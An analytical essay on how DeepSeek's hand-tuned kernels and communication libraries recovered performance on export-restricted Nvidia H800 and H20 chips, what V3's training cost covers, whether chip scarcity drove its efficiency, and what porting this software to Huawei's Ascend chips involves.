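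The other 112 SMs are multiplying matrices at the same time and rely on the L2 cache for their tiles. A token in transit passes through the chip once, so caching it would only displace data that those SMs will need again. DeepSeek used customised PTX instructions and tuned the size of the pieces it sends, which greatly reduced L2 cache use and interference with the computing SMs.

DeepSeek's published communication library, *DeepEP*, uses a PTX instruction meant for reading data that doesn't change while a kernel runs. DeepSeek used it on buffers that other chips write to during that time, with an option that tells the chip not to keep a copy in the SM's own L1 cache. Nvidia's specification leaves the result undefined. DeepSeek found in tests that Hopper returned the correct data, and much faster. Other chip models might not return the correct data, so *DeepEP* has a switch that turns these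 instructions off.

The library also reflects the cluster that DeepSeek built it for. Nous Research added it to the training program TorchTitan and reported in *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP* that the kernels for traffic inside a server scaled poorly as the group of chips sharing the experts grew. DeepSeek's second version of *DeepEP* reaches up to 1.3 times the first version's peak performance and needs as little as a quarter of the SMs.

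#### "Bypassing CUDA"

In early 2025, news reports described this work as bypassing Nvidia's software. The article *DeepSeek's AI breakthrough bypasses industry-standard CUDA for some functions* traced the idea to an analysis by the Korean brokerage Mirae Asset Securities. In *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 2*, Lattner (2025) repeated the popular claim that using PTX directly had made DeepSeek's breakthrough possible, and asked what "bypassing" CUDA meant.

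DeepSeek bypassed CUDA C++ only in parts of some kernels, where it used PTX instead. PTX has been part of the CUDA platform from the beginning, and only Nvidia's assembler or driver turns it into code for an H800. DeepEP and DeepSeek's matrix-multiplication library, DeepGEMM, both require Nvidia's CUDA toolkit.

Writing in PTX also makes it harder to switch from Nvidia to another manufacturer's chips. A company can recompile a Triton program for another chip if the compiler supports that chip, but it has to rewrite hand-written PTX. It may have to rewrite PTX even for Nvidia's next chip. The first release of DeepSeek's *DeepGEMM* required Hopper's architecture-specific features, so it could not run on an A800 or a B200. DeepSeek later added support for data-centre Blackwell chips.

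PTX instructions helped DeepSeek get more from the H800 by reducing the overhead of moving tokens, but they couldn't restore the NVLink bandwidth that Nvidia had cut.

### What better kernels are worth on the same chip

The largest recent software gain came on AMD's MI355X, a competitor to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Shan and colleagues measured how fast the chip served DeepSeek-V4-Pro, starting on the day of the model's release in April 2026. By day 26, throughput had risen more than 100-fold.

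On the first day, the chip had produced only one or two tokens per second for each user. AMD lacked working kernels for many of V4's new operations, so the software fell back on PyTorch's general-purpose ones. These write every intermediate result to main memory, and the host processor has to launch each small step separately. The experts also ran in FP8 because the published FP4 weights didn't work.

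The first round of fixes produced the biggest percentage gain. A few days later, AMD's engineers replaced the general-purpose attention code with TileLang kernels and got the FP4 weights working, which halved the traffic for the experts. They then wrote kernels for an operation that V4 performs in every layer, and by 19 May they had replaced the last fallbacks. The testers also raised the number of simultaneous requests to 1,024, which extended the measurements to higher throughput.

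The MI355X started out slower than the H200, even though it has 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth to the H200's 4.8. It overtook the H200 partway through this work, and then at low response speeds. Most of the 100-fold gain therefore brought the MI355X up to the speed that a chip of its class should have had from the start.

The B200's results give a better idea of how much tuning adds to software that already works. Its output under vLLM, with each user receiving 50 tokens per second, rose about 1.7 times, from 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt on release day to nearly 500,000 by 5 June. At the 2.17 kilowatts that Shan and colleagues allow for each GPU, output rose from about 650 to 1,085 tokens per second per GPU. Kernels account for only part of this gain, because the engineers also improved scheduling and spread the experts over more chips.

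Gains on single operations can be even smaller. DeepGEMM's first release multiplied the experts' matrices 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast as a tuned version built on CUTLASS, Nvidia's kernel library. By April 2025, DeepSeek had raised DeepGEMM's best speed on the H800 to 1,550 trillion operations per second, about 78% of the FP8 peak, so further tuning can add little speed to that operation.

FlashAttention-3 doubled the speed of attention on the H100, but attention is only one part of a model's computation. If attention takes a third of a training step, doubling its speed shortens the step by a sixth.

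A mismatch between kernel and model can cause errors on Nvidia's chips too. TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own serving software, had a kernel that worked only for vectors of 4,096 numbers, the length V4-Flash uses. V4-Pro's vectors have 7,168, so a check in the software correctly blocked the model from running. Nvidia's engineers removed the check without changing the kernel, and for more than a week the software produced corrupted text when running V4-Pro. Shan and colleagues supplied the fix.

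### TileLang and the cost of moving to another chip

A developer who writes the same 100 kernels by hand for each of three kinds of chip has to write 300 programs. A higher-level language than CUDA C++ can reduce that to 100 programs and one compiler back end for each kind of chip, plus any tuning the chips still need.

*TileLang* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language that separates what a kernel calculates from how the chip schedules it. For a matrix multiplication, the programmer reserves space for two input tiles in shared memory and one result tile in registers. A loop then copies in a piece of each matrix and multiplies the pieces. The compiler assigns the work to threads, arranges the data in memory and overlaps the copying with the arithmetic.

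Triton also works with tiles, but it hides decisions about threads and memory layout from the programmer. Wang and colleagues found that this makes it harder to write kernels with unusual number formats, which often require PTX and exact control over where data goes. TileLang lets programmers override the compiler on these points. In tests on Nvidia and AMD GPUs, its kernels matched and sometimes beat the manufacturers' libraries.

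Written in ordinary PyTorch, DeepSeek's V4 model would have needed hundreds of small operations. *DeepSeek-V4* describes how the company replaced most of them with fused kernels written in TileLang. The company also moved the host processor's checks of kernel inputs from Python to generated code, which cut checking time from tens or hundreds of microseconds per launch to less than one.

For large matrix multiplications, DeepSeek replaced Nvidia's cuBLAS library with DeepGEMM throughout, so that a token would produce exactly the same bits in training and in serving. The sum of floating-point numbers depends slightly on the order in which they are added, and cuBLAS can change that order when the number of tokens in a batch changes. DeepSeek also made TileLang follow the conventions of Nvidia's compilers, so that engineers could compare a TileLang kernel bit for bit with a hand-written CUDA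 one.

TileLang's original compiler had no back end for Huawei's Ascend chips, but developers have been building an Ascend version since 2025. With such a back end, a DeepSeek engineer can keep a kernel's description of the calculation and let the compiler produce Ascend instructions. The engineer still has to choose new tile sizes and decide again which data to keep in which memory, because Ascend's cores divide matrix and other work differently from Nvidia's. Someone also has to write and tune basic operations, such as copying and multiplying tiles, for the new chip.

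AMD's engineers used TileLang to produce a usable attention kernel for the MI355X within days, then replaced it with a Triton kernel a few weeks later. DeepSeek published only the CUDA version of MegaMoE, although the method also works on Ascend.

AI systems may reduce the remaining labour. Kernels suit them because a program can check each attempt against a slow but correct version and measure its speed. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut the model's total training time by 1%. Ascend kernels are harder because models have far less public code to train on. MultiKernelBench, a 2025 benchmark that covers Nvidia, Huawei and Google chips, found that models did worse on platforms that appeared less often in their training data. Coding models have improved greatly since then, so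 the shortage of engineers who can write fast Ascend kernels is probably less of a constraint than it was in 2025.

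## How much performance software recovered on restricted Nvidia chips

DeepSeek's kernels and pipeline schedules are the main evidence for the claim that low-level programming let a laboratory with a restricted chip come close to the performance of the unrestricted version. People often merge this with two looser claims about DeepSeek-V3, that it matched the models of much richer companies and that it cost very little to train. Either of those could be true even if DeepSeek's programmers had recovered no performance, because a better architecture or better data also makes a model stronger or cheaper.

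The claim about matching richer companies has fair support. In the tests that open the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3 beat the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on all six benchmarks. It trailed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three of them, which covered general knowledge, graduate-level science and software repair. The relevant measure of how well the chips ran, however, is MFU, not benchmark scores.

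### V3's utilization

Dividing V3's arithmetic by all 2.79 million of its chip-hours gives an MFU of about 33%, but that total includes two stages after pretraining. Pretraining alone took 2.664 million hours on 2,048 H800s:

- Arithmetic needed: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.29 × 10²⁴ operations
- Chip time: 2.664 million × 3,600 = 9.59 × 10⁹ seconds
- Average speed: 343 trillion operations per second per chip

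That is 35% of the H800's BF16 peak and 17% of its FP8 peak.

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek give higher figures, 38.9% or 43.7% of the BF16 peak depending on the method, because they count more of the arithmetic as necessary. The factor of six covers only multiplications by the model's parameters and leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other in attention. The difference doesn't come from assuming faster training, since their 272.8 billion tokens a day works out at 1,542 tokens per second per chip, practically the same as the rate calculated from the chip-hours.

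| What counts as necessary arithmetic | Billion operations per token | Trillion operations/s per chip | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | 222 | 343 | 35% | 17% |
| Parameters, and attention to earlier tokens | 250 | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| The same, plus the attention scores that the model masks out | 280 | 432 | 44% | 22% |

The middle row is the fairest, because a good attention kernel skips most of the masked scores. An outside calculation by Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, came to about 37%.

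V3 did most of its multiplications in FP8 but kept attention in higher precision, so neither peak is quite the right comparison. A chip that ran attention at its full BF16 speed and everything else at its full FP8 speed would average about 1,770 trillion operations per second. V3 reached 22% of that.

DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are probably slightly too low. It says each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and its total of 2.664 million is exactly that figure times 14.8 trillion tokens, so it seems to have multiplied a steady rate by the number of tokens instead of adding up logged time. The company reports no rollbacks, but a two-month run on 2,048 chips normally loses some time to hardware failures, so true average utilization was probably a little lower.

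### Comparison with Llama 3.1 and later Nvidia results

Most Western companies do not publish their utilization, but Meta reported an MFU of 38% to 43% on up to 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. It also published the model's total chip-hours, so the same calculation is possible.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | H800 | H100 |
| Main number format | FP8 | BF16 |
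| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Arithmetic (parameters only) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours | 2.66 million | 30.8 million |
| Trillion operations/s per chip | 343 | 341 |

Training Llama took 11.6 times as many chip-hours as training V3 and 11.5 times as much arithmetic. The chips did useful work at almost the same rate in both cases, so V3 needed fewer chip-hours almost entirely because it used fewer parameters per token.

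The equal speeds don't settle whether software compensated for the chip's restrictions, because the two runs differed in other ways that affect speed. V3 used FP8, which doubles the peak speed of most of its multiplications. But it was also a mixture of experts, with smaller matrices and heavy traffic between chips, which makes high utilization harder to reach than in a dense model like Llama. It is hard to say which effect is larger. A clean test would be to train V3 on H100s with DeepSeek's software, but nobody has published one.

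On newer chips, Nvidia first reported 606 trillion operations per second per GPU for V3's architecture with the GB200, and later 1,648 trillion per GPU with 256 GPUs in GB300 racks. Both chips have an 8-bit peak about 2.5 times the H800's. The GB200 result was 1.6 times DeepSeek's 385 trillion on the H800, so DeepSeek got a larger share of its chip's peak speed than Nvidia at first got from the GB200. The GB300 result is 4.3 times DeepSeek's. These ratios are approximate because Nvidia may count operations differently, but software, including the choice of number format, probably explains much of the increase between Nvidia's two results.

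### What an H100 would have added

Even without a direct test, we can put an upper limit on how much performance DeepSeek lost by using H800s instead of H100s. For training V3, an H800 differs from an H100 only in its NVLink speed. If communication between chips took no time or computing resources, the two chips would be equally fast, so an H800 under those conditions would be at least as fast as a real H100.

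DeepSeek says that its schedule hid the expert traffic behind computation. The remaining loss came from the 20 SMs, out of 132, that it reserved for moving tokens. Using them for arithmetic would have made the chip at most 132 / 112 = 1.18 times as fast. By this rough estimate, DeepSeek's H800s ran at no less than 85% of the speed that H100s would have reached with the same model and software. The estimate assumes that speed rises in proportion to the number of SMs, and it ignores any slowdown from transfers and arithmetic competing for memory. Faster links would not have shortened the pipeline bubble, which took 2.06 seconds of each 19.9-second training step, according to Zhao and colleagues.

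An H100 cluster would probably have gained much less than 18%, because it would have needed most of those 20 SMs too. V3's traffic between servers goes over InfiniBand, which the 2022 rule did not slow down. DeepSeek gave each GPU an InfiniBand card to offset the weaker NVLink, but Nvidia's H100 servers also have one per GPU.

Inside each server, the H800's reduced NVLink could have served about 13 experts per token, but V3 used only eight. An H100's faster NVLink would have been idle more of the time.

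DeepSeek's overlapping techniques mostly solved a problem that H100 owners also have. Without them, an H100 cluster with the same layout would also have spent nearly half its time waiting. The slower NVLink mainly took away the option of tensor parallelism. With H100s, DeepSeek might have designed a different model that used tensor parallelism, but nobody can say how well that model would have run.

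DeepSeek trained both V2 and, a few months later, V3 on the restricted H800. Baobao Algorithm Notes puts V3's MFU about 60% above V2's. Some of that gain came from the switch to FP8 and the rest from better scheduling and kernels. The improvement is large, but it doesn't show how close V3's training came to the performance possible on an H100.

The claim that software compensated for the chip's restrictions therefore holds for V3, but the H800 was an easy case because Nvidia had not reduced its arithmetic speed. Software only had to keep the arithmetic units busy while data was in transit.

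### The H20 as the opposite case

The H20 has fast links and memory but only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. Software improves performance by reducing the time arithmetic units sit idle, and an H20 has much less idle time to recover during training. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, measured DeepSeek's matrix-multiplication kernels on H20s at 89% of the FP8 peak, or about 263 trillion operations per second. A perfect kernel would be only 12% faster.

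An H20 that sustained half its FP8 peak throughout a training run would perform 148 trillion operations per second, while V3's H800s averaged 385 trillion. DeepSeek would have needed 2.6 such H20s to replace each H800, even at two and a half times the utilization V3 achieved. Better kernels cannot make up the difference, but a developer can buy more chips, train for longer or design a model that needs less arithmetic.

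#### Why it suits serving

The picture changes when the model writes answers. Liu relates MFU to model bandwidth utilization (MBU), the share of a chip's memory bandwidth that goes to necessary reading:

MFU / MBU = operations per byte in the work / operations per byte the chip can do at its peak

Liu applied this to a model like DeepSeek-V3.2, a 671-billion-parameter successor to V3, answering 64 requests at once. The work comes to about 11 operations per byte. The ratio is low because each token uses only eight of 256 experts per layer, but 64 tokens choosing independently use most of them:

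1 − (1 − 8/256)⁶⁴ = 87%

The chips must read nearly the whole model at every step, and they do little arithmetic with each weight. An H20 can perform 74 FP8 operations per byte read, and an H100 about 590. If both use 80% of their memory bandwidth, the H20's MFU is 12% and the H100's is 1.5%. The H100's extra arithmetic capacity therefore goes unused in this job, and the H20 reads memory 19% faster.

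Arithmetic speed limits how fast a chip can process a user's prompt, because it can handle thousands of tokens together. An H100 can therefore be up to 6.7 times as fast as an H20 at this step. A laboratory with both H800s and H20s can use the H800s to train models and process prompts, and the H20s to generate answers and the text that reinforcement learning requires.

#### Two ways to arrange 16 H20s

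Software still matters a good deal on the H20, especially for how many users fit in memory. The limit on simultaneous requests is

requests = (memory − weights − overhead) × S / (context length × bytes stored per token)

where the memory figures are for one chip and S is the number of chips that share out the stored context. V3's attention stores about 70 kilobytes per token, so a context of 8,192 tokens takes 576 megabytes. It stores one compressed vector that all attention heads use. If tensor parallelism divides the heads among 16 chips, every chip needs its own copy of every vector, and S is 1. Liu calculates that 16 H20s can then hold about 70 requests. If each chip instead handles attention for its own users, S is 16 and the limit rises to about 644.

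Tensor parallelism is faster when few people are waiting, because all 16 chips work on one answer. Liu estimates it is 2.4 times as fast for a single user. Liu's figures are calculated limits based partly on measured chip and network speeds, and Liu had not yet checked them against a full serving test.

Engineers have used both arrangements. Liu recounts that LMSYS and the Chinese company Ant Group served a DeepSeek model on 16 H20s. They used tensor parallelism within each eight-chip server to read prompts. To write answers, they had each chip compute attention for its own users and spread the experts over all 16 chips. The production cluster that Liu studied also had 16 H20s, but it used tensor parallelism throughout.

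Communication software made a large difference on that cluster. Liu measured 12.6 GB/s when chips exchanged tokens through Nvidia's standard library, while DeepSeek's DeepEP came close to the full speed of the network. But for small transfers, DeepEP took about 60 microseconds, twice the time needed to send the data itself.

### Which savings depended on the H800

Only some of the techniques that made V3 efficient were related to export controls. Sparse experts had the largest effect on training. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 took 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for Alibaba's dense Qwen 72B and 2,448 billion for Llama 405B.

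Compressed attention, which DeepSeek calls multi-head latent attention, mainly helps with serving. For each token, ordinary attention stores a key and a value for many heads, while V3 stores a short vector from which it can reconstruct them all. V3 needs 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 405B, so the same memory holds about seven times as much context.

| Technique | Reported benefit | Where it works |
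|---|---|---|
| Sparse experts | About a tenth of Llama 405B's arithmetic per token | Any accelerator |
| Compressed attention | About a seventh of Llama 405B's stored context | Any accelerator |
| Predicting an extra token | Text generation 1.8 times as fast | Any accelerator |
| FP8 training | Up to twice the BF16 speed in matrix multiplication | Chips with FP8 units, including the H100 |
| DualPipe and DeepEP | Expert traffic hidden behind arithmetic | Clusters with slow links between servers; DeepEP's kernels are for Nvidia chips |
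| At most four servers per token | Fewer InfiniBand transfers | Clusters of small servers |
| No tensor parallelism in training | No heavy traffic over NVLink | Any cluster, but most useful with weak NVLink |

Only the technique in the last row is clearly a response to the chip's reduced NVLink. The techniques in the first two rows saved far more, and they would have saved about as much on an H100.

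### What the $5.6 million covers

The claim that V3 was cheap to train comes from a table in DeepSeek's technical report. The company multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour to get $5.576 million. Pretraining accounts for $5.328 million of that, the extension to longer contexts for $238,000 and post-training for $10,000. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs of architectures, algorithms and data.

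It also excludes salaries and, apparently, the cost of other models that V3 relied on. DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series to help teach V3 to reason, but the 5,000 chip-hours are very unlikely to include building that model.

The cost of V3's final training run is meaningful when compared with the cost of other models' final runs. At $2 per GPU-hour, training Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $62 million, 11 times as much as V3's final run. Comparing V3's final run with another company's entire research budget is a mistake, because DeepSeek also needed chips for many experiments before it could start a successful two-month run. Renting 2,048 H800s at the same price for a full year would cost $36 million.

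Outside estimates of DeepSeek's total resources are uncertain but far exceed what $5.6 million would buy. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* put the company's investment in GPUs at more than $500 million and its access at around 50,000 Hopper chips of various kinds. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* cites leaked minutes of a 2026 investor meeting, according to which DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series GPUs, most of them delivered in the preceding two months. DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless a large share of the 50,000 chips were H20s or belonged to DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer.

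DeepSeek's models were cheap to serve as well. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* cites DeepSeek's own February 2025 analysis, which put R1's daily revenue at $562,027 and its profit at 545% of costs. That implies costs of about $87,000 a day. DeepSeek described the revenue as theoretical, calculated as if every token were billed at R1's full price, so the actual margin was smaller.

### Did scarcity cause the innovation?

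Many people have concluded from V3 that export controls backfired by forcing Chinese developers with too few chips to find efficiency gains that American companies could ignore.

Comments by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, support the first half of the argument. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that DeepSeek had never been short of money and that its difficulty was the bans on advanced chips. The claim about money is believable, since High-Flyer managed about $8 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Zhao and colleagues designed a network that could connect 16,384 GPUs, but "policy and regulatory constraints" limited it to just over 2,000.

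According to a transcript of the 2026 investor meeting, Liang also made the second half of the argument. Asked where Chinese models were stronger, he named cost and said of American companies that "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability", as translated in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, notes that the company did not confirm the document's authenticity. Liang was also asking investors for money, which gave him a reason to emphasize a cost advantage.

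The claim that chip restrictions led to DeepSeek's efficiency techniques is sound for choices that suit the H800, such as avoiding tensor parallelism. It is much weaker for the portable techniques, which produced most of the savings. Liang told an interviewer in 2024 that compressed attention began when a young researcher reviewed how attention mechanisms had developed and thought of designing an alternative. A team then spent months making it work. He did not mention a chip shortage in that account, though he said elsewhere in the interview that DeepSeek studied new architectures to get more from limited resources.

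Laboratories with unrestricted access to chips had also done much of the groundwork. DeepSeek's technical report credits many of them:

- Google researchers had split experts across chips in GShard by 2021.
- Microsoft researchers had published a framework for FP8 training in 2023, and Nvidia already offered FP8 training in its own software.
- Nvidia's CUTLASS library was the source of the method of moving partial sums out of the Tensor Cores for more precise addition.
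- Researchers at Meta had proposed predicting several tokens at once in 2024.

DeepSeek combined and extended these ideas, but companies with plenty of H100s evidently had reason to work on efficiency too. A technique that halves the cost of training lets a company with many chips train a larger model.

In 2024, Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones because of weaker architectures and training methods, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. His estimate is also hard to reconcile with the idea that scarcity makes laboratories efficient, since it suggests that the laboratories with more chips were up to four times as efficient. He presented DeepSeek's work as an attempt to catch up.

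Other Chinese companies faced the same export rules, but Liang's interviewer observed that most of them copied the architecture of Meta's Llama, so scarcity alone was not enough to make companies develop their own. Liang thought Chinese companies lacked confidence and knowledge of how to organise talented people, and he let anyone on his team use the training cluster without approval.

DeepSeek's work before and after the first controls cannot be compared, because High-Flyer founded the company in 2023, when those controls were already in force. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also publish too little about their training runs to show which efficiency gains they had missed. Most plausibly, the controls influenced how DeepSeek arranged its work on the chips and made efficiency more urgent, but were not the source of its most valuable ideas.

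Chinese developers mostly describe the shortage as a handicap. In the minutes Zhang reports, Liang attributes all of China's shortfalls in talent, models and applications to differences in computing power, and puts DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies. He says DeepSeek could not train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all its new funding, more than $7 billion, on computing. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called computational scale the most significant disadvantage, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

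## Moving the techniques to Huawei's Ascend chips

A developer that switches from H100s to H800s can keep nearly all of its software, but one that switches to Huawei's Ascend chips has to replace the kernel language, the communication library and every hand-written kernel. In return, it can buy its accelerators without a US licence. DeepSeek now serves many of its users on Ascend. There is less evidence that Ascend chips can also pretrain large models, and most of it comes from Huawei.

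### Separate cores for matrix and vector work

In an Nvidia SM, Tensor Cores and ordinary cores sit side by side and share fast memory. Huawei's Ascend chips divide the work between separate matrix and vector cores. Matrix cores, which Huawei calls cube cores, do the large matrix multiplications. Vector cores do most of the rest, such as softmax, normalisation and conversion between number formats. Shan and colleagues explain that each kind of core can run its own program. Each of the two dies in an Ascend 910C has 24 matrix cores and 48 vector cores, according to Huawei's paper on its CloudMatrix384 system.

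This separation adds overhead when data passes from one step to the next. In attention, a matrix core computes a tile of scores, a vector core applies softmax, and a matrix core multiplies the resulting weights by the values. For a tile of 128 × 128 scores, 64 kilobytes move to the vector core as 32-bit numbers and 32 kilobytes return in BF16. FlashAttention-3 keeps these numbers in an SM's registers. On the 910B and 910C, they have to pass through the L2 cache or main memory. The Ascend 950 adds a direct path between the two kinds of core.

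The 950 also has a communication engine, which can fetch data from another chip, add it to local data and store the result without occupying the matrix or vector cores. DeepSeek had to reserve some of the H800's SMs for similar work, and in its V3 technical report it asked chip makers for a co-processor to do it instead. Shan and colleagues note that Google's and Amazon's AI chips also have such engines, so Huawei may not have taken the idea from DeepSeek.

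A small Arm processor on the chip handles work full of branches and special cases. When DeepSeek-V4 generates an answer, it plans how to divide the attention work among the cores, based on the length of each user's text. The Arm processor does this once per pass through the model, while the other cores are calculating. On an Nvidia system, the host processor often does this planning, which can leave the GPU idle.

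Huawei sells the 950 in two versions with the same processor dies but different memory. The 950PR is for processing prompts and for recommendation systems, and the 950DT is for generating answers and for training. In September 2025, Huawei announced memory bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s for the PR and 4 TB/s for the DT. To reach full computing speed at 8-bit precision, the PR must do about 625 operations for each byte it reads from memory, compared with 250 for the DT. Prompt processing easily reaches 625, so the PR's cheaper memory barely slows it down.

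### Making up for weaker chips with larger systems

The 910C has about three-quarters of the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic and a third of the B200's. The 950DT, at 8 bits, has half of the H100's and 22% of the B200's. Huawei compensates by joining many more chips with fast links. Kun Tan, who directs a Huawei software laboratory, compared the company's 384-chip CloudMatrix with Nvidia's 72-chip rack in a 2025 talk, *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models*:

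| Whole system | Nvidia NVL72 | CloudMatrix384 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 |
| Peak arithmetic, thousand trillion operations/s | 180 | 300 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 576 | 1,229 |
| Link bandwidth, TB/s | 130 | 269 |

Huawei's system uses 5.3 times as many chips as Nvidia's to get 1.7 times the arithmetic throughput and about twice the memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that it draws 3.9 times as much power, or 2.3 times as much per operation.

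The 950DT is limited by its computing speed rather than its links. DeepSeek can hide expert traffic in V4-Pro if a chip performs at most 6,144 operations in the time it takes to send one byte. If the 950DT's announced 2,000 GB/s counts both directions, the chip performs 1,000 FP8 operations per byte, compared with 5,000 for a B200. It would then have about six times the link bandwidth that DeepSeek's formula requires.

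A large domain also makes up for slower memory. If V4-Pro's 384 experts were spread over 128 950DT chips, each chip would hold three per layer and could read them in 26 microseconds. With 64 Blackwell chips, the read would take the same time, because each chip's memory is twice as fast but it would hold six experts per layer.

### What developers rewrite in CANN

CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, includes a kernel language, libraries of ready-made operations, a communication library and a compiler that plans the order of the work. Huawei began releasing CANN's source code in August 2025. A model written in ordinary PyTorch needs few changes because an adapter maps PyTorch operations to Huawei's kernels, but the layers below PyTorch have to change.

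| Purpose | On Nvidia GPUs | On Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| Writing kernels | CUDA C++ | Ascend C |
| Exchanging data between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Fused attention in training | FlashAttention | NPU Fusion Attention |
| Splitting a model for training | Megatron | Megatron with Huawei's MindSpeed |
| DeepSeek's matrix multiplication | DeepGEMM | DeepGEMM-Ascend |
| DeepSeek's expert traffic | DeepEP | DeepEP-Ascend |

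Software can depend on Nvidia even for moving data between chips. In reinforcement learning, the chips that train a model must regularly send its new weights to the chips that generate answers. Programs often do this with Nvidia's NCCL library. vLLM Ascend's *Release notes* record that the developers of this Ascend version of vLLM had to write a replacement based on HCCL.

The ideas behind the kernels transfer more easily than the code. In 2024, Huawei introduced MC², a set of programs that fuse arithmetic and communication. They split a large multiplication into pieces and send each finished piece while the chip calculates the next, much as MegaMoE does with its waves.

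DeepSeek did much of the remaining porting itself. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend support for six of its tools, including TileLang, its matrix-multiplication and communication libraries, and its attention library FlashMLA. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes an exchange in which Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek can buy, and DeepSeek supplies demanding models and the engineers to make them run well.

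FlashMLA's speed is one measure of how well the port succeeded. The table shows its speeds in trillions of operations per second. In *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, the business reporter 赵 (2026) reports these figures from DeepSeek's documentation. In sparse attention, each token attends only to selected earlier tokens.

| Sparse attention | Ascend 950 | B200 | Ascend as share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
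| Reading prompts | 425 | 1,350 | 31% |
| Writing answers | 372 | 1,024 | 36% |

After an update in November, DeepSeek reported 98.5% utilization on the Ascend chip for reading and 86.1% for writing. Both figures imply a peak of about 432 trillion operations per second, probably in 16-bit arithmetic. The B200's kernel reaches 60% of that chip's 16-bit peak when reading prompts. The Ascend kernel probably does better partly because a slower matrix unit is easier to keep busy. FlashAttention-4 showed that softmax takes as long as the matrix arithmetic on Blackwell. For this operation, DeepSeek's programmers can gain almost nothing more on the Ascend chip, and the remaining gap with Nvidia's chip is due to the hardware.

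### Huawei's own training runs

Huawei has published two detailed accounts of training large models on Ascend. They report utilization, which press accounts of Chinese training runs often leave out.

#### Pangu Ultra

Pangu Ultra is a dense model with 135 billion parameters. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports that Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 NPUs (neural processing units, Huawei's name for its accelerators). Each server held eight chips, and each chip had a 25 GB/s connection to other servers, half the speed of the connections DeepSeek used for its H800s. Huawei trained 128 copies of the model in parallel, each divided into eight pipeline stages, and used tensor parallelism across the eight chips in each server.

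With so many copies, each one received only 16 micro-batches per step, which left the pipeline idle for much of the time. The share of idle time is

idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + n × v)

where p is the number of pipeline stages, n the number of micro-batches and v the number of separate groups of layers on each chip. With one group per chip, the result is 7 / 23, or 30%. Huawei gave each chip six smaller groups, which cut the idle share to 7 / 103, or 6.8%. That brought MFU to about 43%, and fused kernels and other changes raised it to 52%.

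The run needed about 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as DeepSeek-V3. If each NPU had the peak speed of one 910C die, 376 trillion operations per second, training took at least 77 days. Huawei reports that pretraining had no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in error that can damage a model. It credits this to changes in the model's normalisation and starting weights, which would work on any chip. Pangu Ultra is the best public evidence that Ascend chips can complete a long pretraining run, but it is a dense model, the easiest kind to train efficiently.

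#### Pangu Ultra MoE

The second model resembles DeepSeek-V3 much more closely. It has 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, and Huawei trained it on about 6,000 NPUs. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that the engineers first simulated around 10,000 possible model shapes on the Ascend 910B. They chose 61 layers with vectors of 7,680 numbers and 256 experts per layer. V3 has the same number of layers and experts, but its vectors have 7,168 numbers.

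Wider vectors suit these chips because they add more arithmetic than memory traffic, and the 910B can do a lot of arithmetic relative to its memory bandwidth. The team also made the dimensions of its matrices multiples of 256. The matrix core multiplies 16 × 16 blocks, and multiples of 256 still divide evenly into these blocks after the model is split over several chips.

Huawei used eight-way tensor parallelism, which DeepSeek had avoided, and spread the experts over far fewer servers. It also rejected DualPipe because it requires a second copy of the parameters, and built a different schedule that also overlaps one micro-batch's communication with another's computation. The table shows how MFU rose, calculated from the cumulative gains Huawei reports.

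| Change | MFU afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 18.9% |
| Recomputing selected results, or moving them to the host's memory | 21.9% |
| Overlapping communication with arithmetic | 24.3% |
| Reducing delays from the host processor | 28.2% |
| Fused kernels | 30.0% |

The third change brought the largest gain, about 16%. Before it, the host processors launched work too slowly to keep the chips busy, a problem due more to immature software than to chip design.

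The final 30.0% is below the 39% to 44% that DeepSeek's engineers calculated for V3, and the gap in tokens per chip is much larger. Huawei's cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 240 per chip. DeepSeek's H800s processed 1,542 each, more than six times as many, on a model of nearly the same active size. At Huawei's rate, V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would have taken 117 days on 6,000 NPUs, while DeepSeek's pretraining took 54 days on 2,048 H800s.

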